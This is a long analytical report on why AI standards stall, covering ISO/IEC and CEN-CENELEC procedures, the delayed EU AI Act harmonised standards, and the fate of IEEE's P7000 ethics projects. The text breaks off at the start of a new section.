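# Why AI Standards Stall, and What That Predicts for Safety Evaluations and Safety Cases

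## How is a standard made, and when has it stalled?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, test methods or definitions for a product, service or organisation's way of working. One standard sets the size of A4 paper, and another specifies how a laboratory drops a weight on a climbing rope to test whether it holds. Most standards are voluntary until a law, regulator or customer gives people a reason to follow them.

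Since about 2016, standards bodies and governments have tried to write standards for artificial intelligence, on matters like bias, robustness, transparency and risk management. Some of these efforts led to published standards. Others ran years late, such as the work on European standards to support the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI), or ended with no text, such as some of IEEE's projects on ethical design. Committee work is slow even when it goes well, so lateness alone is weak evidence of a deeper problem. Three other causes are plausible: conflicting interests under rules that demand broad agreement, too few of the right experts and companies taking part, and properties, such as fairness, that nobody can yet measure reliably. It now matters in practice which of these does the most damage, because companies and governments want standards for testing advanced AI models and for arguing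 that an AI system is safe.

### Who writes standards, and who votes

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. Their joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The European equivalents are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC have had a joint AI committee, JTC 21, since June 2021, and ETSI grew out of telecommunications. IEEE, the international engineers' association, also writes standards, but individual members or organisations vote on them rather than countries.

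A company has no vote at ISO and has to work through its national body, which can appoint the company's engineers as experts. Under the newest edition of ISO and IEC's common rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), each national body chooses its role in every committee. A P-member must vote and contribute to meetings, while an O-member receives the papers and may comment. In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote, and outside organisations with liaison status can comment but not vote.

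These rules define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, whose interests are important enough to count. An objection is sustained only if somebody has voiced it in a minuted meeting and kept it up. The leaders must then try in good faith to settle it, but they need not succeed, since "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto". If they still doubt whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough, and the losing side may appeal.

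So one stubborn delegation cannot formally stop a text, but it can delay it, because the leaders have to hear the delegation out and every extra round of drafting takes months.

### One document, from proposal to publication

Suppose the Dutch national body wants an international standard for testing how well image-recognition software works in fog. It submits a proposal, names a project leader and, if it can, attaches a first draft. The P-members then vote, normally over twelve weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and enough of the approving countries also nominate experts. A committee with sixteen or fewer P-members needs nominations from four of those countries, and a larger one needs five. The nomination rule is a crude check that someone is available to do the work. In a planning chart for its committees, ISO counts the time a standard takes from the project's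 approval.

Next, a working group of experts writes a working draft and revises it until the group agrees. The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. It produces new drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus or the committee gives up. Most of the technical argument is meant to happen at this stage. The directives don't limit the number of drafts, except through the project's overall deadline.

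In the next stage, the enquiry, every national body, including those that did not take part in the committee, has twelve weeks to vote and comment on the draft. To pass, the draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The second condition is usually harder to meet. For example, if thirty countries vote, all of them P-members, eight votes against will defeat a draft that the other twenty-two support. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

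A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the text normally returns as a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two tests, and no further technical changes are allowed. If a draft fails the enquiry, it can go to another vote, return to the committee, or be published as a lesser type of document, or the committee can end the project.

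Those comment and voting periods take 26 weeks after the project's approval, even if there is only one committee draft and no trouble. ISO/IEC (2024), the supplement that governed SC 42 until October 2026, offered committees tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months from approval to publication, so three years is within the normal range and not a sign of trouble.

The timetable can also change. ISO/TC 154, the committee for standards in commerce and administration, registered a revision of ISO 7372, a directory of data elements for trade, on 6 November 2023 with 24 months to finish. Within four months the project leader thought this was too short. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) moved the project to the 36-month track, with a committee draft due in February 2025, the enquiry in September 2025 and publication in November 2026. The project was then officially on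 time, though a year behind its original plan.

European standards go through a similar sequence, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026) plans five weeks of editing, eight of translation and twelve of voting for the enquiry, then five, five and eight weeks for the formal vote. The total is 43 weeks, not counting the time needed to answer comments. National members cast weighted votes, according to Standards Norway's training slides, *Opplæringstrinn II* (2020). Once a European standard passes, members must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so losing a European vote has greater consequences for a country than losing one at ISO, where adoption is optional.

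### What kind of document comes out

In ordinary speech, "standard" can mean several kinds of document, and the differences matter when a committee cannot agree on what it set out to write.

| Document | What it may contain | Vote that approves it | Review or end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review date within five years |
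| Technical Specification (ISO/IEC) | Requirements, often on a subject still developing | Two-thirds of P-members voting | First review date within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification (ISO/IEC) | Requirements, for an urgent need | Simple majority of P-members voting | Ends or changes type within six years |
| Technical Report (ISO/IEC) | Information only | Simple majority of P-members voting | First review date within five years |
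| European Standard | Requirements | Weighted vote of national members | Review within five years |

ISO/IEC explicitly offer lesser types of document for committees to publish when a full standard stalls. A committee that cannot settle every technical issue in time may publish a Technical Specification while it keeps seeking agreement on a full standard. A Technical Report is much weaker, because it cannot contain even a recommendation.

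A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request, to turn the requirements of an EU law into technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. This is called the presumption of conformity, and the European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove otherwise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that this effect comes from the citation, not the standard itself. An annex has to match the standard's clauses to the articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match while the text is still in draft. The Commission does its own review after publication. A harmonised standard can therefore pass its formal vote and go on sale without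 giving its users any legal benefit.

Codes of practice are made outside the standards process. A government or agency usually negotiates one with companies and other parties, and chooses the timetable and rules. The European Commission has endorsed such a code for general-purpose AI models, and describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The code carries no presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards provide.

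### Process and performance

Any of these documents can regulate an organisation's conduct or a system's results. A process standard sets out what an organisation must do and document. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, is a process standard that describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. A performance standard sets the result a system must achieve and the test used to show that it does. Bisconti and Galisai give a hypothetical example for a tool that helps doctors sort patients, with minimum rates for detecting true cases and for correctly clearing healthy people at stated levels of disease in the population.

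They argue that a general AI standard cannot contain numbers like these, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They propose that general standards supply the duties and the families of tests, and that each sector add its own thresholds. This is sensible, but somebody else still has to write the document that sets those thresholds. An outside laboratory also needs more than a threshold to check a requirement. The requirement has to define the test closely enough for different laboratories to get similar results, and state how much variation between runs is acceptable, since the same AI model can give different outputs to the same input.

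The two newer subjects, safety evaluations and safety cases, divide along similar lines. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to inform a judgement about risk. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks on an isolated network and count how many it completes. A standard for evaluations could cover only good laboratory practice, or it could also specify the test and the result that should cause alarm.

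A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence that can include evaluation results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bisconti and Galisai recommend using the closely related assurance case for AI and updating it whenever the model or its conditions of use change. They add that assessors need a common template and vocabulary before they can challenge an assurance case properly.

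### When projects and documents expire

ISO has tightened its project deadlines in steps. In an undated notice, it announced that projects not published within five years, down from seven, would be cancelled automatically, and it attributed the change to industry demand for faster work. The 2024 rules for SC 42 went further by also requiring each project to have its enquiry draft registered twelve months before the publication deadline at the end of its track. A committee about to miss either date could send the draft forward, publish a Technical Specification, cancel the project, or request a single extension of up to nine months. If it did nothing, the project was cancelled automatically.

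New rules took effect on 5 October 2026. In a circular to its committees, ISO (2026) replaced the three tracks with a single limit of 36 months for every project to reach the approval stage, when the final vote is held. A project that has not reached the enquiry by month 30 ends automatically. Full standards and their amendments can get one extension of up to 12 months, but Technical Specifications and Technical Reports get none. Preliminary work items, which committees use to explore subjects not yet ready for a proposal, now end after 24 months instead of 36. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association, explains that projects already under way face cancellation if they are past 36 months, while any that already had an extension move to the new limit of 48 months.

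ISO calls the new timeline stricter, and it is stricter than the old five-year limit, but a committee that was on the 36-month track has gained some time because its old clock ran to publication and the new one stops at the approval stage. Both sets of rules also include an exemption that is particularly relevant to performance standards. Time that laboratories spend trying out a test method and comparing their results does not count, and the committee can put the project on hold while they do it.

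Deadlines may cause problems of their own. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a blog post by a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, predicts less polished standards and a new incentive for obstruction, because a national body that dislikes a project can now try to prolong the arguments until the deadline passes. The author calls this a somewhat cynical personal opinion and gives no examples. The reasoning holds, though, because a delay that was once only annoying can end a project when the time limit is fixed.

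IEEE gives each project a time-limited authorisation (PAR). It normally runs for four years, to the end of the calendar year, and the standards board can extend it. The board can also withdraw projects as routine administration. The minutes of a December 2024 meeting list a smart-city reference architecture, P2413.1, among the authorisations up for "administrative withdrawal" (IEEE, 2025). Such entries don't include the reason a project ended.

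Published documents are harder to get rid of than unfinished projects. From May 2027, each ISO or IEC document carries a "stability date", by which its committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. The first falls within five years of publication, and each confirmation can extend the date by up to twelve years. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the board considers moving a standard to inactive status once ten years have passed since its approval. Withdrawing a standard requires a ballot in which at least half the voters respond and three-quarters of the vote is in favour. In Europe, a Technical Specification lasts three years and can be renewed once for three more.

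### Four outcomes

A project is *delayed* if it reached a stage after the target date for that stage. The target date is the first one the body set, because committees can revise their targets, as ISO/TC 154 did, and a project would never look late if its committee postponed the deadline whenever it fell behind.

A *stalled* project is still open but has missed its target date and has not reached its next formal stage. It can be stalled even if experts are circulating working drafts and meeting every month. Outsiders can judge progress better by the formal stages, because they leave dated public records, which meetings mostly don't.

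A *lapsed* project or document has expired or been withdrawn, cancelled or abandoned. Lapsing does not always mean failure. A committee may drop a project because another body has already published something suitable, and ISO/IEC tell committees to cancel or convert work that will arrive too late for the market to use. The status entry does not include the reason, so finding it requires another source.

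The fourth outcome is a document *published without its test*. The committee set out to specify a result and a way of checking it, but the finished text lacks one or both. For instance, the committee may have planned to specify how accurate a system must be, but ended up telling the provider to choose suitable measures and record the reasons. An auditor can check that the reasons are on file, but cannot use the document to decide whether the system is accurate enough. Such a document may be on time or late, and may be a full standard or a Technical Specification, so a reader cannot identify it by its date or title. The reader has to compare the project's original scope, or in European work the Commission's request, with the clauses that the committee finally approved.

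## What happened to the European standards for the AI Act?

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, and the Commission wanted harmonised standards to supply the technical detail. In May 2023 it formally asked CEN and CENELEC to develop them by April 2025 (request M/593). They missed that deadline, and then missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it amended the request in June 2025 (M/613). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

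### A short deadline and little to copy

The European Commission's request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). In a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 listed five main standards: a "trustworthiness framework" covering several of these subjects, and one standard each for risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Further standards on datasets, bias and computer vision would fill in particular parts. The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for them.

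JTC 21 had less than two years to meet its first deadline, and for much of that time the law was not final. The Act's text appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. A committee that starts drafting from a proposal cannot safely match a standard's clauses to articles that legislators may still change.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt the standards SC 42 had already written. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but it decided that the existing management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions from the quality management system in the Act, and asked for a new standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 also turned down joint development with ISO/IEC for two of the key standards in 2024. This let JTC 21 follow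 the Act closely, but it had to do more of the drafting itself.

In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, gave several reasons for the delay: the work was complex, the standards bodies had limited resources, a very large and mixed committee had to reach consensus, and the Commission was asking for standards on matters where no state of the art existed. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. They may be right, but the Commission had also set the deadlines, which gave its officials a reason to look for the problem elsewhere.

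### The emergency measures of autumn 2025

After the second deadline passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice in three weeks.

On 30 September 2025 the boards stopped JTC 21 from registering any new project without a direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The freeze would last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups responsible had dealt with the comments. The boards acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a market need.

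At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards went further and asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. The boards also allowed drafts that passed the enquiry to be published without the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the aim as having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

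That target was already too late for the law as it then stood. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission would still have to review each published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Even if the accelerated plan worked perfectly, companies would have had to comply for some months without the standards.

Skipping a final vote is not very unusual, since ISO does it for drafts that need no technical changes. Postponing the response to comments was a more serious departure. A working group ordinarily answers the enquiry comments and corrects the text before the formal vote, but CEN-CENELEC said that under the shortcut JTC 21 would deal with them in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. A national body that found a mistake at the enquiry would have to vote against the whole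 draft or accept the mistake until the next edition.

In a letter, the leaders of several of the projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identifies trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the main subjects of the fast-tracked drafts, and reports that drafters warned the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

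CEN and CENELEC replied on 23 October, the day the letter became public. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that they called the departure "exceptional" and said it was meant to get the standards delivered on time. Their own statement adds that the working groups would see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to the complaint about who decides. A working group normally has to agree on a draft before it leaves the group, but here it could only comment on a draft that somebody else had finished. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair later prepared a plan for carrying out the measures, taking the experts' concerns into account.

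In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. He sees a conflict between meeting the law's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. That seems right, though the conflict was so sharp partly because the deadline had been unrealistic from the start.

The measures do not seem to have produced the speed that the boards wanted. At the Copenhagen meeting, JTC 21's members saw a new calendar with strict time limits for answering comments. The December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave some of the dates. A draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight would enter enquiry on 23 January 2026, and one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. JTC 21 then divided the first draft into three. The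 logging part went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That was four months later than the new calendar had set and more than fifteen months after the catalogue's due date of 12 February 2025. It might have been later still without the drafting group.

Some of the rework came from the Commission's own checks. In late 2025, it reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and found that the draft needed a series of improvements before it could give users a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission also confirmed that every requested standard would be assessed before its enquiry. An early check is better than discovering after publication that a standard cannot be cited in the Official Journal, but it adds a stage at which a draft can be sent back.

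Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. In the summer of 2025, before the emergency measures, she opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption of AI standards. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency around their development (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

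### Where each requested standard stands

In a July data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's national standards body counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but only one, EN 18286 on quality management, is a standard the Commission requested.

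| Subject of the request | Project | Position in late 2025 | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider the text | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Joint draft with transparency and human oversight; enquiry planned for January 2026 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
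| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Part of the same joint draft | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Part of the same joint draft | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 | No general standard under this title among the major projects in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Redrafting after the Commission's review | In development, July 2026 |
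| Datasets, with a separate standard on bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Working drafts expected around the end of the year | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Editorial team restarted; enquiry planned by February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |

The Luxembourg list doesn't give stages, so some of the projects it counts as in development may have entered enquiry by then. None had been published by October, though, and the target of late 2026 looks out of reach for most of them. For example, if the logging standard's twelve-week enquiry vote opened on 28 May, it closed on 20 August. On CEN-CENELEC's ordinary schedule, the formal vote stage takes another 18 weeks, which leads to 24 December with no time for answering comments. JTC 21 could meet the target only by using the shortcut or compressing the normal steps.

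### How EN 18286 got through

JTC 21's second working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began the meeting that produced the drafting group. The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, and the catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC announced the publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, calling it the first standard in support of the Act. Records differ on the publication date. The catalogue gave 4 August when the standard was still at the voting stage, and European Parliament Research gives October. The Luxembourg body, however, had already listed it as published in July.

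The first standard to finish appears not to have used the shortcut. The catalogue lists only its stage and no vote count, which would be weak evidence alone, but the standard's description also changed after the enquiry draft. That draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later description in the catalogue omits improvement and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. JTC 21 therefore seems to have revised the text after the enquiry, whereas the shortcut would have left such changes to the next edition.

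It was still fast, with exactly 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote. The ordinary schedule takes up 18 of those weeks, which leaves two for comments unless some steps overlapped.

The contents of EN 18286 help to explain its speed. It is a process standard, and its drafters had good existing standards to draw on. The enquiry draft takes many of its definitions from ISO's common text for management systems, and two annexes match its clauses with those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001. The draft requires a provider to plan how it will comply, assign responsibilities, keep documents, monitor its systems after sale and report serious incidents. It covers data management in less than a page. Another annex explains how it relates to the other harmonised standards, which are supposed to cover subjects such as risk and datasets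 in detail. JTC 21 could therefore finish EN 18286 without agreeing on how to measure bias or how accurate a system must be.

The Official Journal does not appear to have cited EN 18286 as of early December 2026. The catalogue listed it as "Not Harmonized" in June, while CEN-CENELEC announced it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. Both can be correct, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as one adopted at the Commission's request, which can happen before the Journal cites it. A company that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption of conformity until the Journal cites the standard.

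### Risk management, in the same working group

The working group that agreed on EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was also responsible for prEN 18228, the one on risk management. The two projects are unusually comparable because they had the same voting rules, the same law behind them and at least some of the same people. The quality management draft went out to enquiry in October 2025, with a note that prEN 18228 was still a working draft. The enquiry draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026, seven months later.

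According to ETUC's newsletters, by November 2025 the group had dealt with the requests to reconsider the definitions and the clause on the risk management system, and was working through those on the risk management process. By December the total number of requests had passed 400. The group was also reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to, which was late in the process to be settling that question. It aimed to finish the draft in mid-December.

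The group had already set aside a catalogue of AI risks, for which members had contributed material, so that the main standard could move faster. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026 as a separate project. Luxembourg's July list includes a technical report in development with the working title "Check List for AI Risks Management". If that is the same work, the catalogue will be published as a technical report, which cannot contain requirements.

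Risk management is also mostly a matter of process, so the delay to prEN 18228 counts against a simple theory that process standards move quickly and performance standards stall. A more likely explanation is that the risk standard must address questions that the quality standard could refer elsewhere. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on the scope and strength of fundamental rights. A manufacturer can rank the ways a machine might injure someone by likelihood and severity, but it is harder to rank a risk of discrimination that way or to say how much of that risk is acceptable. This comparison covers only two documents, and the number of requests does not show how many concerned substance rather than wording.

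### The law moves instead

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. The proposal also set deadlines by which the rules would have started to apply even without the standards.

Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made the latest dates fixed. Their amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, or the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original duties would have started. It moved the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys, medical devices and machinery,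 the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One clear advantage of the fixed dates is that the duties will start on the same day however fast JTC 21 works, unless the legislators intervene again. Under the Commission's version, anyone who wanted to postpone the duties would have gained from a slow committee, at least until the latest dates.

*Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, calls the standards' late arrival the primary rationale for the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems. The regulation gives a second cause, which is that member states were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for assessing conformity. Together, the two delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. There was also political pressure to simplify EU rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo,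 a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". In her view, finished standards would not have fixed the underlying problem.

The Commission's first proposal is the best evidence that the late standards were a real reason for the delay and not just a pretext. It included later dates for the duties to start, but also a link that could start them sooner once the standards were ready. Officials who only wanted a pretext could have proposed the later dates alone. But the national authorities were late too, so the original date might have slipped even if the standards had been on time.

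### Is AI unusually slow?

When the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation in October 2026, it said that developing a European standard took six years on average and that it wanted to cut this to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) and Executive Digest's *UE quer reduzir de seis para quatro anos prazo para criar normas* (2026) both reported the six-year figure. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request to publication. The other requested standards have so far taken about 43 months, which is long but still well below the six-year average.

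The comparison is rough, because an average can be measured from the first request or from a project's approval, and to publication or to citation. But the AI standards are not slow compared with a six-year average under any plausible way of counting. The original deadline was unusual because it allowed only about a third of that time. If the remaining standards took the full six years from the request, they would appear in May 2029, after both new dates for the high-risk duties.

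Other industries have waited longer. Smith cites EN 197-1, the European cement standard, whose revision has gone on for more than a decade and forced the industry to look for other routes. Cement is an old technology with an established state of the art, so a long delay does not by itself show that a property is hard to measure.

Radio equipment is a closer parallel to AI because the missing standards concerned cybersecurity. Smith writes that until the EU harmonised the EN 18031 standards in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body, because without a harmonised standard they could not assess their own products against some of the obligations. Companies that had no control over the delay bore its cost, much as AI providers would have if the August 2026 date had stood.

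In June 2026, the Commission was still adding references to harmonised standards for medical devices, nine years after the regulation they support. DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR* lists new and amended references on subjects from biological evaluation to washer-disinfectors. Some of these references update existing standards, as any active field requires, so they don't all indicate delay. But Smith reports that slow harmonisation in the sector led to the use of "state-of-the-art" standards in the meantime.

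European standards can be cited about two years after the law they support. The law that provides for digital product passports, electronic records that accompany a product, dates from 2024, like the AI Act, and the European Commission (2026) adopted a decision on 14 July 2026 to cite a set of standards for them, including one on data exchange protocols. But companies that exchange data all benefit from using the same protocol, and an engineer can test whether two systems communicate. A stricter clause on bias or human oversight in an AI standard raises a provider's costs without helping its product connect to anyone else's. CMS draws a similar contrast between standards that let technologies work together, such as those for video encoding, and AI standards, which companies need in order to comply with the law.

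## Which AI projects at IEEE and ISO/IEC were dropped or left unfinished?

Unlike JTC 21's work, the ethics standards that IEEE began in 2016 had no law or deadline behind them, so they depended more heavily on whoever chose to take part. IEEE numbers them from P7000 and drops the P, which marks an unfinished project, when a standard is approved. The series grew out of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018), in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, described the aim as turning the initiative's statement of principles into guidelines that industry could use, and counted eleven projects then under way.

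The first fifteen projects, P7000 to P7014, make a good test group because IEEE started them within about three and a half years, under one set of rules, and they were not selected for having failed.

### Ten of the fifteen finished

IEEE's catalogue gives the authorisation and board approval dates for most of these projects. The ranges in the table are estimates. IEEE seems to have numbered the projects in order, so a missing authorisation date should fall between those of the projects numbered before and after it. Committee minutes narrow the range for P7013 and P7014. For 7007, 7009, 7010 and 7014, the estimates use only the year of approval, which is part of a published standard's name.

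| Project | Subject | Authorised | Outcome | Years to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | 30 June 2016 | Approved 16 June 2021 | 5.0 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 7 December 2016 | Approved 8 December 2021 | 5.0 |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | 7 December 2016 | Approved 9 February 2022 | 5.2 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | December 2016 to March 2017; again in September 2023 | Approved 11 December 2024 | 7.7–8.0 |
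| P7004 | Child and student data | December 2016 to March 2017; again in June 2020 | Open | More than 9 so far |
| 7005 | Employers' use of employee data | 23 March 2017 | Approved 23 September 2021 | 4.5 |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agents | 23 March 2017 | No standard; authorisation ran to 31 December 2021 | None |
| 7007 | Ontology for ethically driven robots | March to June 2017 | Approved in 2021 | 3.5–4.8 |
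| P7008 | Nudging | 15 June 2017 | Open | 9.2 by August 2026 |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | June to December 2017 | Approved in 2024 | 6.1–7.5 |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | June to December 2017 | Approved in 2020 | 2.1–3.5 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | 6 December 2017 | Open | 8.7 by August 2026 |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 6 December 2017 | Approved 4 November 2025 | 7.9 |
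| P7013 | Facial analysis | December 2017 to August 2018 | Withdrawn in early 2020 | None |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy | August 2018 to December 2019 | Approved in 2024 | 4.0–6.4 |

Two-thirds of the projects therefore ended in an approved document. The median time for those ten was about five years, whichever ends of the ranges are right. But this median leaves out the projects that didn't finish, so it understates how long the work took. It took between 6 and 7.5 years from authorisation for just over half of all fifteen projects to be approved. Only three (7005, 7007 and 7010) seem to have finished before their first authorisation ran out.

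Overruns are common at IEEE, though. On 10 December 2025 the board approved 60 extensions (IEEE SA, 2025), 35 of them for power engineers' documents on subjects such as loading transformers and finding faults in cables. Lateness in the ethics series therefore needs no special explanation. The five projects without a standard might need one, but we can't tell whether that share is unusual without knowing how often IEEE's other projects fail.

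The catalogue's dates can also make a project look newer than it is. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025) gives September 2023 as the authorisation date for 7003, so the project appears to have taken fifteen months, but Koene and his co-authors had already described it in 2018. The entry for P7004 is dated June 2020, but IEEE Transmitter (2017) announced the project three years earlier. Both projects seem to have restarted under new authorisations, and the entries don't include the reasons.

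### The facial analysis group

P7013 had the most restrictive aim of the fifteen. StandICT.eu's *P7013* gives the project's scope as definitions for judging how diverse a set of face images is, rules for reporting accuracy, and a rating system for contexts in which nobody should use the technology. There was demand for such a document. Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms* reported that officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for banning facial recognition. The group's chair, Marie-José Montpetit, supported the temporary bans because she thought many of the algorithms were not yet accurate enough to count as unbiased.

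P7013 belonged to the standards committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT). In August 2018 Joy Buolamwini, known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women, updated the committee on the project, according to the committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 04 Minutes 09 August 2018* (2021). By November 2019 the committee had listed "re-invigoration" of the P7013 group as an action.

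It gave up on that a month later. On 19 December 2019, the members discussed the project's authorisation, the group's leadership and its chances of making progress soon, then dissolved the group with no objections or abstentions. According to IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #13 Minutes* (2019), they also agreed that the work itself should go on, and planned to review the authorisation, look into ISO/IEC's projects on face images, and build connections with industry. In January the committee noted that the authorisation had been "formally withdrawn", and IEEE SA (2020) listed P7013 among the withdrawals in the board's 5 March decisions.

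The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 18 Notes 21 May 2020* (2021) describe an attempt to restart the work. Two meetings in late April on biometric data for identification were well attended, and the work was then to continue as a study group. But the committee's current list, IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, contains no open or published facial analysis standard.

The minutes on P7013's failure list the topics discussed but not the reasons for the decision. The group planned to find contacts among developers, which suggests it had too few, and a lack of leadership may have mattered as much. Measurement seems to have been a smaller obstacle for at least part of the project, because researchers can compare error rates between groups of people on labelled photographs, as Buolamwini had done. Rating forbidden contexts was harder, because no accuracy test can settle whether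 police should scan a crowd, and a company selling the software had little commercial reason to help list places not to use it.

StandICT.eu still listed P7013 as "Under development" after its withdrawal, so a count of active AI standards based on such catalogues can include withdrawn ones.

### An agent that never arrived and a nudge that never ended

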